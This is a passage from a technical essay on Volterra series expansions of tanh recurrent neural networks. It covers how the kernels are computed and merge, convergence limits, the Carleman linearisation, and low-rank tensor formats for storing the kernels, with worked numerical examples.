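$$h_t^{[n]} = J h_{t-1}^{[n]} + \sum_{l=2}^{n} d_l \odot \sum_{n_1+\dots+n_l=n} a_t^{[n_1]} \odot \dots \odot a_t^{[n_l]}.$$

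The products contain only orders lower than $n$, so one can calculate the orders one after another without solving any nonlinear equation. At order four, for example, $d_2$ multiplies $2a^{[1]}a^{[3]} + (a^{[2]})^2$, $d_3$ multiplies $3(a^{[1]})^2a^{[2]}$, and $d_4$ multiplies $(a^{[1]})^4$.

A program can evaluate a truncation on a particular input sequence just by running these linear recurrences together. It needs to compute the kernels only if someone wants to read the coefficients.

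If the operating point is not a fixed point, one can expand around the trajectory the network follows when the input does not deviate. The same recursion holds, but $J$ and the $d_k$ change from step to step, so each coefficient depends on the time as well as on the lags, and every step has its own set of kernels.

### How inputs merge

Unrolling the second-order recurrence gives

$$h_t^{[2]} = \sum_{m \ge 0} J^m \Big( d_2 \odot \big(a_{t-m}^{[1]}\big)^{\odot 2} \Big).$$

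In each term, two inputs travel separately along linear paths until they reach the same unit, $m$ steps before the present. The curvature of that unit's tanh multiplies them, and the product then travels through $J$ as a single signal for the remaining $m$ steps.

For one input number per step, the second-order kernel of unit $p$ is therefore

$$k_2(i,j)_p = \sum_{m=0}^{\min(i,j)} \sum_q (J^m)_{pq}\; d_{2,q}\; K_q(i-m)\, K_q(j-m).$$

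Here $q$ is the unit where the inputs merge, and $K_q(l)$ is the weight of an input in that unit's preactivation $l$ steps later. This weight is the $q$-th entry of $U$ for $l=0$ and of $WJ^{l-1}B$ for $l \ge 1$. The sum over $m$ stops at the smaller lag because the inputs cannot merge before the later one arrives.

Each choice of $q$ and $m$ is a small tree with two inputs. At order three, either all three inputs combine in one unit at one step, with the coefficient $d_3$, or two combine first and their product combines with the third input later, with two factors of $d_2$. The number of trees grows quickly with the order.

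A Wiener–Hammerstein system is a linear filter followed by a memoryless nonlinear function and then another linear filter. The second-order part of a tanh network is a sum of such systems, one per unit, with squaring as the nonlinear function. *Low-rank tensor recovery for Jacobian-based Volterra identification of parallel Wiener-Hammerstein systems* (2021) addresses the inverse problem of identifying such parallel systems through their Volterra kernels. The correspondence fails at order three, where one merge can feed another. The exception is an unbiased network expanded at zero, where $d_2$ vanishes and three inputs can only merge all at once.

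The eigenvalues of $J$ determine how long an interaction lasts. If $J$ is diagonalisable, each linear path is a combination of modes, and each mode shrinks or grows by its own eigenvalue at every step. When modes with eigenvalues $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ merge into a mode with eigenvalue $\rho_3$, their contribution to the second-order kernel is proportional to

$$\rho_1^{\,i}\,\rho_2^{\,j} \sum_{m=0}^{\min(i,j)} \left(\frac{\rho_3}{\rho_1\rho_2}\right)^m.$$

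When $\rho_3 = \rho_1\rho_2$, every possible merging time contributes equally, and the sum is $\min(i,j)+1$. Van Hemmen and colleagues derive the continuous-time version of both formulas and show that when $J$ is not diagonalisable, powers of the lags multiply the exponentials. *Understanding Recurrent Neural Networks Using Nonequilibrium Response Theory* (2020) likewise separates the response kernels of recurrent networks into a static part and a time-dependent part that depends only on the eigenvalues.

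This makes a network easier to interpret, because it has only as many eigenvalues as units, and they set the time scales of the kernels at every order. The static part, rather than the eigenvalues, determines which inputs interact and how strongly. It involves the input weights, the eigenvectors and the curvature of each unit.

### The kernels of a single unit

For the unbiased unit $h_t = \tanh(w h_{t-1} + x_t)$, expanded at zero, the coefficients are $d_1 = 1$, $d_2 = 0$ and $d_3 = -\tfrac13$. The first-order state is $h_t^{[1]} = \sum_i w^i x_{t-i}$, and the third-order recurrence is

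$$h_t^{[3]} = w h_{t-1}^{[3]} - \tfrac13 \big(h_t^{[1]}\big)^3.$$

Consider inputs at lags $i$, $j$ and $l$ that merge $m$ steps before the present. They travel for $i-m$, $j-m$ and $l-m$ steps, and their product travels for another $m$ steps. Altogether this gives $i+j+l-2m$ factors of $w$. Summing over the possible merging times,

$$k_3(i,j,l) = -\tfrac13\, w^{\,i+j+l} \sum_{m=0}^{\min(i,j,l)} w^{-2m}.$$

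When $w$ is between 0 and 1, the largest contribution comes from merging the three inputs as soon as the last one arrives, because each step multiplies the contribution by $w^3$ before the merge but only by $w$ after it.

The third-order effects of old inputs do not fade faster than the first-order effects. With $w = 0.8$, the coefficient of $x_{t-i}$ falls from 1 at lag 0 to 0.512 at lag 3. The coefficient of $x_{t-i}^3$ goes from −0.333 at lag 0 to −0.437 at lags 1 and 2 and −0.395 at lag 3. The cubic correction to an input more than doubles relative to its linear effect over three steps, because the signal passes through another tanh at each step.

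A biased unit also has a second-order kernel. Suppose it rests at $h^* = \tanh(w h^* + b)$, so that $d_1 = 1 - h^{*2}$ and $d_2 = -h^*(1-h^{*2})$, and write $\lambda = w d_1$ for its recurrent Jacobian. The first-order kernel is $d_1\lambda^i$. The argument about merging times now gives

$$k_2(i,j) = d_2\,\lambda^{i+j}\sum_{m=0}^{\min(i,j)}\lambda^{-m} = d_2\,\frac{\lambda^{\max(i,j)} - \lambda^{i+j+1}}{1-\lambda}.$$

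The second-order kernel that van Hemmen and colleagues compute for a scalar differential equation has the same shape as a tanh unit's, a difference between an exponential in the larger lag and an exponential in the sum of the lags. Their kernel is zero when either lag is zero, because their equation adds the input outside the nonlinear function and the input has to enter the state before it can interact with anything. A tanh unit's kernel is nonzero there because the present input is inside the function and interacts immediately.

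For example, let $w = 0.8$ and $b \approx 0.149$, so that the unit rests at 0.5. Then $\lambda = 0.6$ and $d_2 = -0.375$. The two latest inputs have first-order coefficients of 0.75 and 0.45, and the coefficient of their product is $2k_2(0,1) = -0.45$. If both inputs are 0.2, the unit moves up by 0.195, while the first-order expansion gives 0.240 and the second-order expansion gives 0.193.

The formula also shows that long memory increases the relative importance of the second-order terms. For a single input at lag $i$,

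$$\frac{k_2(i,i)}{k_1(i)} = -h^*\,\frac{1-\lambda^{i+1}}{1-\lambda}.$$

In this example, the ratio is −0.5 for the present input and approaches −1.25 for older ones. A unit resting at the same value with $\lambda = 0.95$ would have a ratio approaching −10, so the second-order term for an old input of 0.1 would be about as large as its first-order term. A network that has to hold information for many steps needs some eigenvalues close to 1, unless it stores the information by switching between fixed points. In this unit, at least, a $\lambda$ close enough to 1 to allow a long memory also makes the first-order description less accurate.

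### Two steps with numbers

Two steps of the unbiased unit are enough to see a truncation succeed and fail. Start from $h_0 = 0$ with $w = 0.8$, and let both inputs equal $c$. The first-order states are $c$ and $1.8c$. The third-order part of the first state is $-c^3/3$, and the third-order part of the second state is

$$0.8 \times \left(-\tfrac13 c^3\right) - \tfrac13(1.8c)^3 = -2.211\,c^3.$$

The first term comes from a merge at the first step and the second from a merge at the second step, which accounts for 88 percent of the total. Continuing the recursion through order seven,

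$$h_2 \approx 1.8c - 2.211c^3 + 3.490c^5 - 5.687c^7.$$

| Highest order kept | Both inputs 0.25 | Both inputs 0.5 | Both inputs 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4500 | 0.900 | 1.80 |
| 3 | 0.4155 | 0.624 | −0.41 |
| 5 | 0.4189 | 0.733 | 3.08 |
| 7 | 0.4185 | 0.688 | −2.61 |
| True state | 0.4186 | 0.701 | 0.923 |

For inputs of 0.25, the third-order partial sum is within 1 percent of the true state. For inputs of 0.5, the partial sums alternate above and below the true state, and each error is about 0.4 times the previous one. For inputs of 1.0, each additional order increases the error because the inputs lie outside the radius of convergence. The first-order value of 1.80 is the closest of the four, even though a tanh unit's output is always below 1.

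The middle column makes the truncation look better than it is at capturing how the inputs interact. With both inputs at 0.5, the true interaction is −0.115. The third-order truncation gives −0.180 and the fifth-order truncation gives −0.085. At fifth order, the error is less than 5 percent in the state but 26 percent in the interaction. Most of the state comes from the separate effects of the two inputs, so a truncation can fit the state well and still describe their interaction poorly. Tests of whether a truncation works as an explanation should therefore measure the interactions directly.

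Longer sequences are also harder to approximate. If the same unit receives a steady input, the first-order effects of all past inputs add up to 5 times the input, and the third-order effects add up to about −208 times its cube. With a steady input of only 0.1, the true state settles at 0.391. The partial sums at orders one, three and five are 0.500, 0.292 and 0.521, so they are no longer approaching the true state.

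### Symmetric kernels and what they determine

The recursion does not always give symmetric kernels. One tree for the product $x_t\,x_{t-1}^2$ in the biased unit above shows this. In this tree, the earlier input is squared at step $t-1$, and the result is multiplied by the present input at step $t$, which contributes $2wd_2^2 = 0.225$. In the term $2d_2\,a^{[1]}a^{[2]}$, the first lag belongs to $a^{[1]}$ and the other two to $a^{[2]}$, so the whole 0.225 goes into $k_3(0,1,1)$, and none into $k_3(1,0,1)$ or $k_3(1,1,0)$. Symmetrising the kernel puts 0.075 into each of the three entries and leaves the output unchanged.

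van Hemmen and colleagues call this step cosmetic, and for calculating an output it is, but a comparison of two networks requires it. Boyd and colleagues also show that symmetrising can only reduce the bound on the output that they calculate from the total size of the kernels, so it can only enlarge the range of inputs for which they can guarantee convergence.

The symmetric kernels are unique because one can recover them from the output alone. Take a network at rest, and add a pulse of size $\lambda_1$ at one lag, a pulse of size $\lambda_2$ at another, and so on up to $\lambda_n$. The only terms that contain every pulse exactly once are the $n!$ orderings of a single kernel entry. Therefore

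$$k_n(i_1,\dots,i_n) = \frac{1}{n!}\,\frac{\partial^n y_t}{\partial\lambda_1\cdots\partial\lambda_n}\bigg|_{\lambda=0}.$$

van Hemmen and colleagues use this formula as a measuring technique, which they call differential sampling, for systems whose equations nobody knows. In practice they replace the derivatives with finite differences. For the two latest inputs of the biased unit, one subtracts the two separate responses from the joint response and divides by the product of the pulse sizes. Pulses of 0.2 give −0.410 and pulses of 0.05 give −0.445, compared with the exact −0.45. The technique works equally well on a GRU, where deriving the higher coefficients by hand is tedious, and it is an easy way to check code that derives them from the weights.

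Since the derivatives are taken at zero, the network's response to arbitrarily small inputs determines every kernel. For a finite sequence, the same response also determines the response to large inputs, because two analytic functions that agree near zero agree everywhere. However, adding up the series can fail to give the response to a large input, as the last column of the table shows.

The kernels also do not determine how the network produces its output. The nested merge contributes 0.225 to the coefficient of $x_t\,x_{t-1}^2$, and the merge of all three factors at step $t$ contributes $3d_3\lambda^2 = -0.068$. Experiments on inputs and outputs alone can measure only the total, 0.158. Replacing the tanh at step $t-1$ with its tangent line separates the two contributions, because it removes the nested merge and changes the coefficient to −0.068. Predicting this change of sign requires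 the individual trees, which come from the weights. A truncated series therefore has to keep the trees separate to serve as a circuit, and a table of kernels does not do this.

The same mixing occurs inside a single unit's state. *Dynamics and Computational Principles of Echo State Networks* (2025) compares an echo state network's state to the partial sums of a Volterra series, and suggests that each dimension of the state can store a product of delayed inputs. In a tanh network, a unit normally holds a sum of many such products, in proportions set by the weights. The output weights can isolate one product only if enough units hold the products in different proportions.

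### The theorem for an infinite past

For a fixed number of steps from a fixed starting state, the series converges for all sufficiently small inputs, because the state is a composition of finitely many analytic functions. It is less obvious that the same bound on input size works for sequences of any length. *Differentiable reservoir computing* (Grigoryeva and Ortega, 2019) proves a discrete-time theorem for input sequences that extend infinitely far into the past.

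They consider a filter, meaning a map from input sequences to output sequences. It must be causal (future inputs do not affect the present output) and time-invariant (delaying the input just delays the output). It must also be analytic on a ball of radius $M$ around a constant input $x^*$, and its outputs must stay within a distance $L$ of the output for that constant input. Then, for one input number per step, there is a unique expansion

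$$y_t = y^* + \sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\;\sum_{i_1,\dots,i_n \ge 0} k_n(i_1,\dots,i_n)\,\delta x_{t-i_1}\cdots\delta x_{t-i_n},$$

and the kernels are the $n$-th derivatives of the present output with respect to past inputs, divided by $n!$. These are the same numbers that the recursion produces. For an expansion around zero input, if no input exceeds $rM$ in absolute value, with $r < 1$, the error after keeping orders up to $p$ is at most

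$$\frac{L\,r^{p+1}}{1-r}.$$

This type of bound comes from complex analysis, so $L$ must also limit the outputs for complex inputs, where tanh has poles. Setting $L = 1$ is therefore not valid for every $M$, even though a tanh unit stays between −1 and 1 for real inputs. In the two-step example with inputs of 1.0, choosing $L = 1$ and $M = 10$ would give a first-order error of at most 0.011, but the actual error is 0.877.

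Another theorem in the paper gives conditions under which a network defines an analytic filter. The update must be analytic with bounded derivatives at each order, and it must have a fixed point, for some constant input, where the norm of the recurrent Jacobian is less than 1. A tanh network has bounded derivatives, and the two-unit network from the beginning has a norm of about 0.67 at zero, so it qualifies. A GRU multiplies gates by the state, so its derivatives are not bounded over arbitrarily large states, as the theorem requires. Since its actual states stay between −1 and 1, a version of the condition restricted to a bounded region should be enough.

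The condition on the norm is sufficient but not necessary. Grigoryeva and Ortega give the example of a linear recurrence whose matrix has a large norm but squares to zero. The effect of every input vanishes after two steps, so the filter is still well behaved.

The theorem also requires the input to be summable. When inputs are measured by their largest absolute value, the absolute values of all past inputs must have a finite sum, which excludes a steady signal that has always been on. A second version of the theorem gives older inputs less weight and allows such signals, but Grigoryeva and Ortega prove analyticity for networks only in the unweighted setting. Text and other inputs with a first element always meet the requirement. The requirement also matters little for the one-unit network, whose kernels are summable when $|w| < 1$. Boyd and colleagues require summable kernels instead of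 summable inputs, and their series converges for every sufficiently small bounded input.

A more serious limitation is that the result is local. With $w = 1.5$ and no bias, a tanh unit has fixed points at 0 and ±0.859. The recurrent Jacobian is 1.5 at 0, so the theorem does not apply there. At ±0.859 it is 0.39, and each of these two points has its own Volterra series, with second-order kernels of opposite sign. Neither series can describe the unit's response to an input that pushes it from one of these points to the other, which is how such a unit would store a bit. Similarly, Boyd and colleagues note that in continuous-time systems with several equilibria, a convergent series implies that the input never drives the state out of the region that returns to the chosen equilibrium.

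Nerve cells have the same problem, because a Volterra series cannot continue through a spike. Van Hemmen and colleagues report that a modified first-order kernel, combined with a threshold and the time of the last spike, predicts the spike times of the Hodgkin–Huxley model well, though not perfectly. A trained network that switches between fixed points may need a similar description, with a short series around each fixed point and an explicit rule for switching.

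Grigoryeva and Ortega also give a new proof of a result by Boyd and Chua that requires neither analyticity nor small inputs. The result is that a Volterra series with finitely many terms can approximate any causal, time-invariant filter with fading memory as closely as desired, over all inputs up to a chosen size. The proof uses a linear recurrence whose state depends only on a fixed number of recent inputs, followed by a polynomial. Such an approximation exists even for the inputs of 1.0, where the Taylor series failed. But its coefficients are generally not derivatives of the network, so the recursion does not produce them, and they can change with the range of inputs and the required accuracy.

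## How many terms there are and how to store them compactly

A third-order kernel over 100 lags is a table with a million entries, but most of its coefficients are repeats, and describing the network may take fewer numbers. Each coefficient is a sum over trees, so multiplying out the nested formula gives far more products than there are coefficients. These counts differ by orders of magnitude and are easy to confuse.

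### Distinct monomials

A monomial is a product of inputs without its coefficient, such as $x_t x_{t-1}^2$. With $n$ input variables, the number of distinct monomials of order $N$ or lower, including the constant, is

$$\binom{n+N}{N}.$$

This is because each monomial is a choice of $N$ factors from $n+1$ candidates, the $n$ inputs and the number 1. Candidates can repeat, and the order of the factors does not matter.

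| Input variables | Up to order 2 | Up to order 3 | Up to order 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 66 | 286 | 3,003 |
| 100 | 5,151 | 176,851 | 96,560,646 |
| 1,000 | 501,501 | 167,668,501 | 8.5 trillion |

The number of input variables is the number of lags times the number of components in each input, so a network with ten input components and 100 lags has 1,000 input variables and falls in the bottom row.

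*Tensor Network alternating linear scheme for MIMO Volterra system identification* (Batselier, Chen and Wong, 2016) puts the coefficients of all orders into one table by adding the number 1 to the list of inputs. For $n$ lags at order $N$, this table has $(n+1)^N$ entries, or 1,030,301 for 100 lags at order three. It is almost six times as long as the list of distinct monomials because three different factors can be arranged in six ways. At order ten, the same coefficient appears up to 3.6 million times. Some of the savings reported for compressed kernels come from removing these repeats.

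A tanh network without biases has no even-order terms when expanded at zero, but this removes few terms, because 171,700 of the 176,851 monomials have order three. Text requires many more terms. With one-hot inputs, powers of an input and products within one step add nothing new, but each position can hold any word. For a window of ten words and a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 45 pairs of positions and 2.5 billion word pairs for each, so the pairwise terms alone need about 112 billion coefficients.

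### Trees

A tree describes one way the inputs of a monomial can merge. Suppose every merge has exactly three branches, as in an unbiased unit whose tanh is truncated after the cubic term. If we count left, middle and right branches as different, there are 1, 3, 12 and 55 tree shapes at orders three, five, seven and nine. For $m$ merges, the number of shapes is $\frac{1}{2m+1}\binom{3m}{m}$.

The order-by-order recursion gives the same counts. At order seven, for example, the cubic coefficient multiplies $3(a^{[1]})^2 a^{[5]} + 3a^{[1]}(a^{[3]})^2$. Since $a^{[5]}$ has three shapes and $a^{[3]}$ has one, the total is $3 \times 3 + 3 \times 1 = 12$. The full tanh series also allows merges of five, seven or more inputs, which raises the counts to 1, 4, 21 and 126 at orders three, five, seven and nine. A biased unit also allows pairwise merges, which gives 1, 3, 11 and 45 shapes at orders two,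 three, four and five.

These trees come from a nineteenth-century formula for the derivatives of a composed function, named after Francesco Faà di Bruno:

$$\frac{d^n}{dx^n} f(g(x)) = \sum_{\pi} f^{(|\pi|)}(g(x)) \prod_{B \in \pi} g^{(|B|)}(x).$$

The sum runs over every way $\pi$ of dividing $n$ items into groups. Here $|\pi|$ is the number of groups and $|B|$ is the number of items in group $B$. For $n=3$ there are five ways, but three of them give the same term:

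$$(f \circ g)''' = f'''\,(g')^3 + 3 f''\, g'\, g'' + f'\, g'''.$$

In a recurrent network, $f$ is the tanh of the present step and $g$ is its preactivation. Each group is a set of inputs that merged at an earlier step. Dividing the three terms by $3!$ gives the three terms of the third-order recursion. Applying the formula again at the previous step divides each group further, and a tree records all these divisions.

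Faà di Bruno's formula treats the inputs as distinct, which gives larger numbers than the count of shapes. With cubic merges, there are ten ways to combine five inputs, one for each choice of the three that merge first. At order seven there are 280 ways, and at order nine there are 15,400.

These numbers still don't include the choices of where and when the inputs merge. For the coefficient of $x_{t-10}^5$ in a network of 100 units, again with cubic merges only, the two merges can happen at any two of the 11 steps since the input arrived, which gives 55 possibilities. Each merge can happen in any of the 100 units, which gives 10,000 combinations for each pair of steps. So each tree shape contributes 550,000 terms to this coefficient. Splitting the linear paths between merges into routes through single units would give many more.

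Only the sum of these terms affects the output, but a circuit needs at least some of them separately, as the nested merge in the biased unit showed.

### Products before collecting terms

Expanding the recurrence symbolically produces a third kind of count. Take one unit with a cubic activation, $h_t = a_t - \tfrac13 a_t^3$, where $a_t = w h_{t-1} + x_t$, and start from a zero state. If $h_{t-1}$ is a sum of $N_{t-1}$ products, then $a_t$ has $N_{t-1}+1$ of them. Cubing $a_t$ without collecting equal terms gives $(N_{t-1}+1)^3$ products, so

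$$N_t = (N_{t-1}+1) + (N_{t-1}+1)^3.$$

Starting from $N_0 = 0$, this gives 2, 30 and 29,822 products after one, two and three steps. The highest order after $t$ steps is $3^t$, which is 3, 9 and 27 for these steps.

Most of these products are duplicates. At the second step, the preactivation consists of multiples of $x_1$, $x_1^3$ and $x_2$. These are the first three products, and the cube gives 27 more. Collecting equal monomials leaves 12:

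| Monomials | Products that form each one |
|---|---|
| $x_1,\; x_2,\; x_2^3,\; x_1^9$ | 1 |
| $x_1^3$ | 2 |
| $x_1^5,\; x_1^7,\; x_1^2x_2,\; x_1^6x_2,\; x_1x_2^2,\; x_1^3x_2^2$ | 3 |
| $x_1^4x_2$ | 6 |

After three steps, the 29,822 products combine into 125 distinct monomials, and a third-order truncation keeps only 13 of those. A linear recurrence has $t$ paths after $t$ steps. The nonlinear expansion is much larger, but most of the growth from 2 to 29,822 products comes from expanding without combining like terms.

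### Evaluating the sum without listing it

The cube of the sum of 100 numbers expands into 171,700 distinct monomials, but computing it without expanding takes only 99 additions and two multiplications.

The order-by-order recursion uses the same fact. In a network of 100 units, a third-order truncation keeps three vectors of 100 numbers and multiplies each by $W$ at every step, which takes 30,000 multiplications plus a few hundred for the entrywise products. The result includes every monomial up to order three, at every lag since the start of the sequence, and every tree that contributes to those monomials.

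The weights are already a compact way to store the series, because the coefficients contain much less information than their number suggests. In the unbiased single unit, the weight $w$ determines all 171,700 third-order coefficients. In a network of 100 units with one input number, the 10,200 numbers in $W$, $U$ and $b$ determine the kernels of all orders for all 100 units.

### Paths through products of states

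In 1932, the Swedish mathematician Torsten Carleman found a way to turn a nonlinear differential equation into a linear one by adding variables. The method also works for recurrences. Without input, a single unbiased unit follows $h_t \approx w h_{t-1} - \tfrac13 w^3 h_{t-1}^3$. If $h^3$ is treated as a variable of its own, the equation is linear, and up to third order

$$\begin{pmatrix} h_t \\ h_t^3 \end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix} w & -\tfrac13 w^3 \\ 0 & w^3 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} h_{t-1} \\ h_{t-1}^3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

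This lets us trace effects along paths again, as in a linear recurrence. A third-order effect starts in the variable $h^3$ and shrinks by a factor of $w^3$ at each step until the merge, when it passes to $h$. After that, it shrinks by a factor of $w$ at each step.

With an input, the square of the state is needed as well:

$$\begin{pmatrix} h_t \\ h_t^2 \\ h_t^3 \end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix} w - w x_t^2 & -w^2 x_t & -\tfrac13 w^3 \\ 2w x_t & w^2 & 0 \\ 3w x_t^2 & 3w^2 x_t & w^3 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} h_{t-1} \\ h_{t-1}^2 \\ h_{t-1}^3 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} x_t - \tfrac13 x_t^3 \\ x_t^2 \\ x_t^3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

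The matrix now depends on the input, so a path from an early input passes through edges whose strength depends on later inputs. Multiplying the matrices out gives the Volterra terms again. *Explicit Error Bounds for Carleman Linearization* (2017) describes the continuous-time version of this method as an effective way to compute the Volterra series of a large class of systems. For $w = 0.8$ and two inputs of 0.5, the matrices above give a final state of 0.632, the third-order recursion gives 0.624, and the true state is 0.701. The two approximations differ because multiplying the matrices also produces a fifth-order term, which the recursion drops.

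Gralewicz and Kowalski, in *Continuous time evolution from iterated maps and Carleman linearization*, explain why the method works for any analytic recurrence. For a function $f$ of one variable, they define an infinite matrix $M(f)$ whose entry in row $j$ and column $k$ is the coefficient of $x^k$ in $f(x)^j$. Composing functions then corresponds to multiplying matrices:

$$M(f \circ g) = M(f)\,M(g).$$

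The row for $j=1$ contains the Taylor coefficients of the composed function, so this equation is Faà di Bruno's formula in matrix form, without the factorials. Running a recurrence for $t$ steps corresponds to raising its matrix to the power $t$.

A third-order version of a network of $d$ units has $d + d^2 + d^3$ variables, because it includes every product of two or three states as well as the states themselves. For $d = 100$ that is 1,010,100 variables, or 176,850 after removing duplicates such as $h_1h_2$ and $h_2h_1$. The recursion needs only 300 numbers for the same order, because a tanh network never multiplies the signals of two different units.

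The added paths are also hard to interpret. A node in the enlarged network might represent the product of units 3, 17 and 62, which is unlikely to be interpretable if the individual units aren't. Engineers use the method mainly to apply linear tools to nonlinear systems, for example in verifying that a controller is safe or in quantum algorithms, which can only perform linear operations on their states.

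### The error from cutting off the products

In discrete time, a truncated system can be exact for a limited number of steps. In *Moment Propagation of Discrete-Time Stochastic Polynomial Systems using Truncated Carleman Linearization*, Pruekprasert, Takisaka and colleagues (2019) study recurrences with a polynomial update of degree $p$ and random coefficients. They prove that a system with all products up to degree $N$ gives the exact average of the $j$-th power of the state after $t$ steps as long as $j\,p^t \le N$. Without randomness, the case $j = 1$ gives the exact state. For a cubic unit, degree 27 is enough for three steps, but ten steps would require degree 59,049. Once $j\,p^t$ exceeds $N$, the error depends on how large the dropped products are.

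Gralewicz and Kowalski show that the matrix is upper triangular when the recurrence has no input and the expansion is around a fixed point. Higher powers of the state then affect lower ones but not the other way round, so cutting off the matrix at degree $N$ leaves the remaining coefficients unchanged. The truncated system therefore computes exactly the Taylor polynomial of degree $N$ in the starting deviation, and its error is the ordinary Taylor remainder.

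Truncation can fail badly for the logistic equation, $dx/dt = x(1-x)$, which describes growth that levels off at 1. Zhu, Higuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Fixing Divergence in Carleman Linearization via Analytical Continuation*, find that the truncated solution follows the true one for some time and then diverges, however many variables they include. For a starting value of 0.1, the truncated system with $K$ variables gives the first $K$ terms of a geometric series with ratio $-0.1(e^t - 1)$.

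| Time | True value | 4 variables | 8 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.232 | 0.232 | 0.232 |
| 3 | 0.691 | −8.5 | −121 |

The series converges only up to about $t = 2.4$, although nothing unusual happens to the true solution at that time. Zhu and colleagues sort the terms by powers of $e^t$, which gives a slightly earlier limit of 2.2. To prevent the divergence, they replace $e^t$ with a new variable, $e^t/(e^t + c)$, which stays below 1 at all times. This amounts to multiplying each term by a factor between 0 and 1 that suppresses it at late times. For the starting value of 0.1, the method works if $c$ is below 9. With $c = 4$, eight variables reproduce the whole curve, but with $c = 12$ the series still diverges. The corrected sum is a better approximation, but its terms are no longer the Taylor terms that describe how the starting value affects the outcome.

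*New convergence results for Carleman linearization* (Boreale and Collodi, 2026) bounds the error in continuous time by tracking how it reaches the original variables. The linear part of the equation leaves the degree of a product unchanged and the nonlinear part raises it by at most $p-1$, so at least $D/(p-1)$ nonlinear interactions separate a state variable from the products dropped by truncating at degree $D$. Each interaction contributes a factor that depends on the strength of the nonlinearity, the size of the state and the length of time. If these factors are small enough, the error shrinks geometrically as $D$ increases.

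The time factor grows with the length of the interval, so the guarantee generally holds only for a limited time. It can hold indefinitely if the linear part shrinks disturbances quickly enough and the state stays small. For the logistic example, the formulas guarantee convergence up to about $t = 1.4$, somewhat more than half the true limit. In tests on two standard oscillators, the bounds they give were considerably tighter than those of *Explicit Error Bounds for Carleman Linearization*.

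The extra variables can be functions other than powers of the state. *Beyond Carleman Linearization of Nonlinear Dynamical System* (2025) also examines Carleman–Fourier linearisation, a variant for systems whose equations contain sines and cosines. With any such choice, the new variables are still hard to interpret.

### Storing kernels as products of short lists

A large kernel can also be stored compactly if its table of values has low rank. The simplest table of order three has rank one, which means it is a product of three functions, each of a single lag, $k_3(i,j,l) = u(i)\,v(j)\,w(l)$. The corresponding system multiplies three weighted sums of the past inputs. A table of rank $R$ is a sum of $R$ such products, so a table of order $N$ over $n$ lags takes about $NnR$ numbers to store instead of $n^N$.

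Kilic and Batselier (2025), in *A Fully Probabilistic Tensor Network for Regularized Volterra System Identification*, used this form for a third-order series with 100 lags. Their data came from a laboratory system in which a pump fills an upper water tank that drains into a lower one. The 1,024 measurements were far too few to determine 176,851 coefficients separately. Kilic and Batselier started with rank 20 and used a statistical method that removes components the data do not support. Over ten random starts, the final rank averaged 2.5, so 600 to 900 numbers replaced the full set of coefficients.

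Kilic and Batselier's method had a typical prediction error of 0.51 and took about 14 seconds. Two earlier methods assume that the kernels decay with the lag. One had an error of 0.54 and a published time of six and a half hours, and the other had an error of 0.48 and a published time of roughly two minutes. The new method learned the decay from the data, and when they switched off this part, the error rose to 0.69.

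A person could inspect two or three components of three curves each. This is the most encouraging result here for anyone who wants to interpret a Volterra series, although water tanks are probably much simpler than a trained network.

The tensor train, which Batselier and colleagues use, is a more flexible format. It stores one small table of matrices per factor. Choosing an input for each factor selects one matrix from each table, and multiplying these matrices gives the coefficient. If the matrices are $r \times r$, the storage grows as $Nnr^2$. The computer can sum over all inputs within each table before multiplying, which evaluates the whole series without calculating individual coefficients.

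The most striking test by Batselier and colleagues had order ten and seven lags, which gives a table of 1.07 billion entries. Their algorithm fitted it in 1.6 seconds with matrices no larger than $8 \times 8$. However, the table has only 19,448 distinct coefficients, and the test system was very easy to compress. They had set each kernel entry to $\exp(-k_1^2 - \dots - k_i^2)$, so the term of each order is a power of the same weighted sum of seven inputs. On a second test with noisy data, the version of the algorithm that sets the matrix sizes automatically tended to overfit.

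Martínez-Peña and Orús (2025), in *A tensor network approach for chaotic time series prediction*, compared a related model with 500-unit echo state networks on 70 chaotic systems. The tensor model predicted most of the systems better and could train at least ten times faster. It used at most four lags and order four, so it had no more than 4,845 distinct monomials. The comparison favoured polynomials because all 70 systems have polynomial equations of degree four or less.

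Interactions between inputs close together in time often need more detail than those between distant inputs. Spanbauer and Hunter (2020), in *Coarse-Grained Nonlinear System Identification*, therefore keep the entries near the diagonal of the kernel, where the lags are similar, and approximate each block away from it with a low-rank table. Storage then grows as $2^N N n \log n$. They modelled the brightness of a tungsten filament with a second-order kernel over 128 lags. Trained on one second of data, their model explained 99.4 percent of the variance in new data, compared with 97.5 percent for a full kernel and 93.5 percent for a linear model. With plenty of data, the full kernel did equally well. They did not test higher orders, where the savings would be much larger.

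| Test | Full table | Distinct coefficients | Numbers stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batselier and colleagues, order 10, 7 lags | 1,073,741,824 | 19,448 | about 4,200 |
| Kilic and Batselier, order 3, 100 lags | 1,030,301 | 176,851 | 600–900 |
| Spanbauer and Hunter, order 2, 128 lags | 16,384 | 8,256 | 1,920 |

The savings in the top and bottom rows are less than fivefold relative to the number of distinct coefficients. Only the water-tank model is hundreds of times smaller.

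Applying low-order filters one after another can also produce high orders. Roheda and Krim (2020), in *Conquering the CNN Over-Parameterization Dilemma*, stack second-order Volterra filters to recognise actions in videos. By their formulas, a fourth-order filter over ten inputs has 11,110 parameters, while two second-order filters of the same length have 220. Their model with eight filters had 4.6 million parameters. When trained from scratch on the images alone, it classified 58.7 percent of the videos in a standard dataset correctly, compared with 38.2 percent for a single Volterra filter. Each extra filter doubles the order, so eight filters reach order 256, not the $2^{128}$ that their formula would give. A recurrent network reaches high orders in the same way, except that it uses the same weights at every step.

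### Which format fits a recurrent network

All of these kernels came from data, so the results do not tell us whether the kernels of a trained recurrent network compress equally well. For a single biased tanh unit, we can work it out. The second-order kernel from the recursion, for $i \ge j$, is

$$k_2(i,j) = \frac{d_2}{1-\lambda}\;\lambda^i\,\big(1 - \lambda^{j+1}\big).$$

This is a function of $i$ times a function of $j$, so every block on one side of the diagonal has rank one, and Spanbauer and Hunter's format stores the kernel exactly. In a network of $d$ units, these blocks have rank at most $d$.

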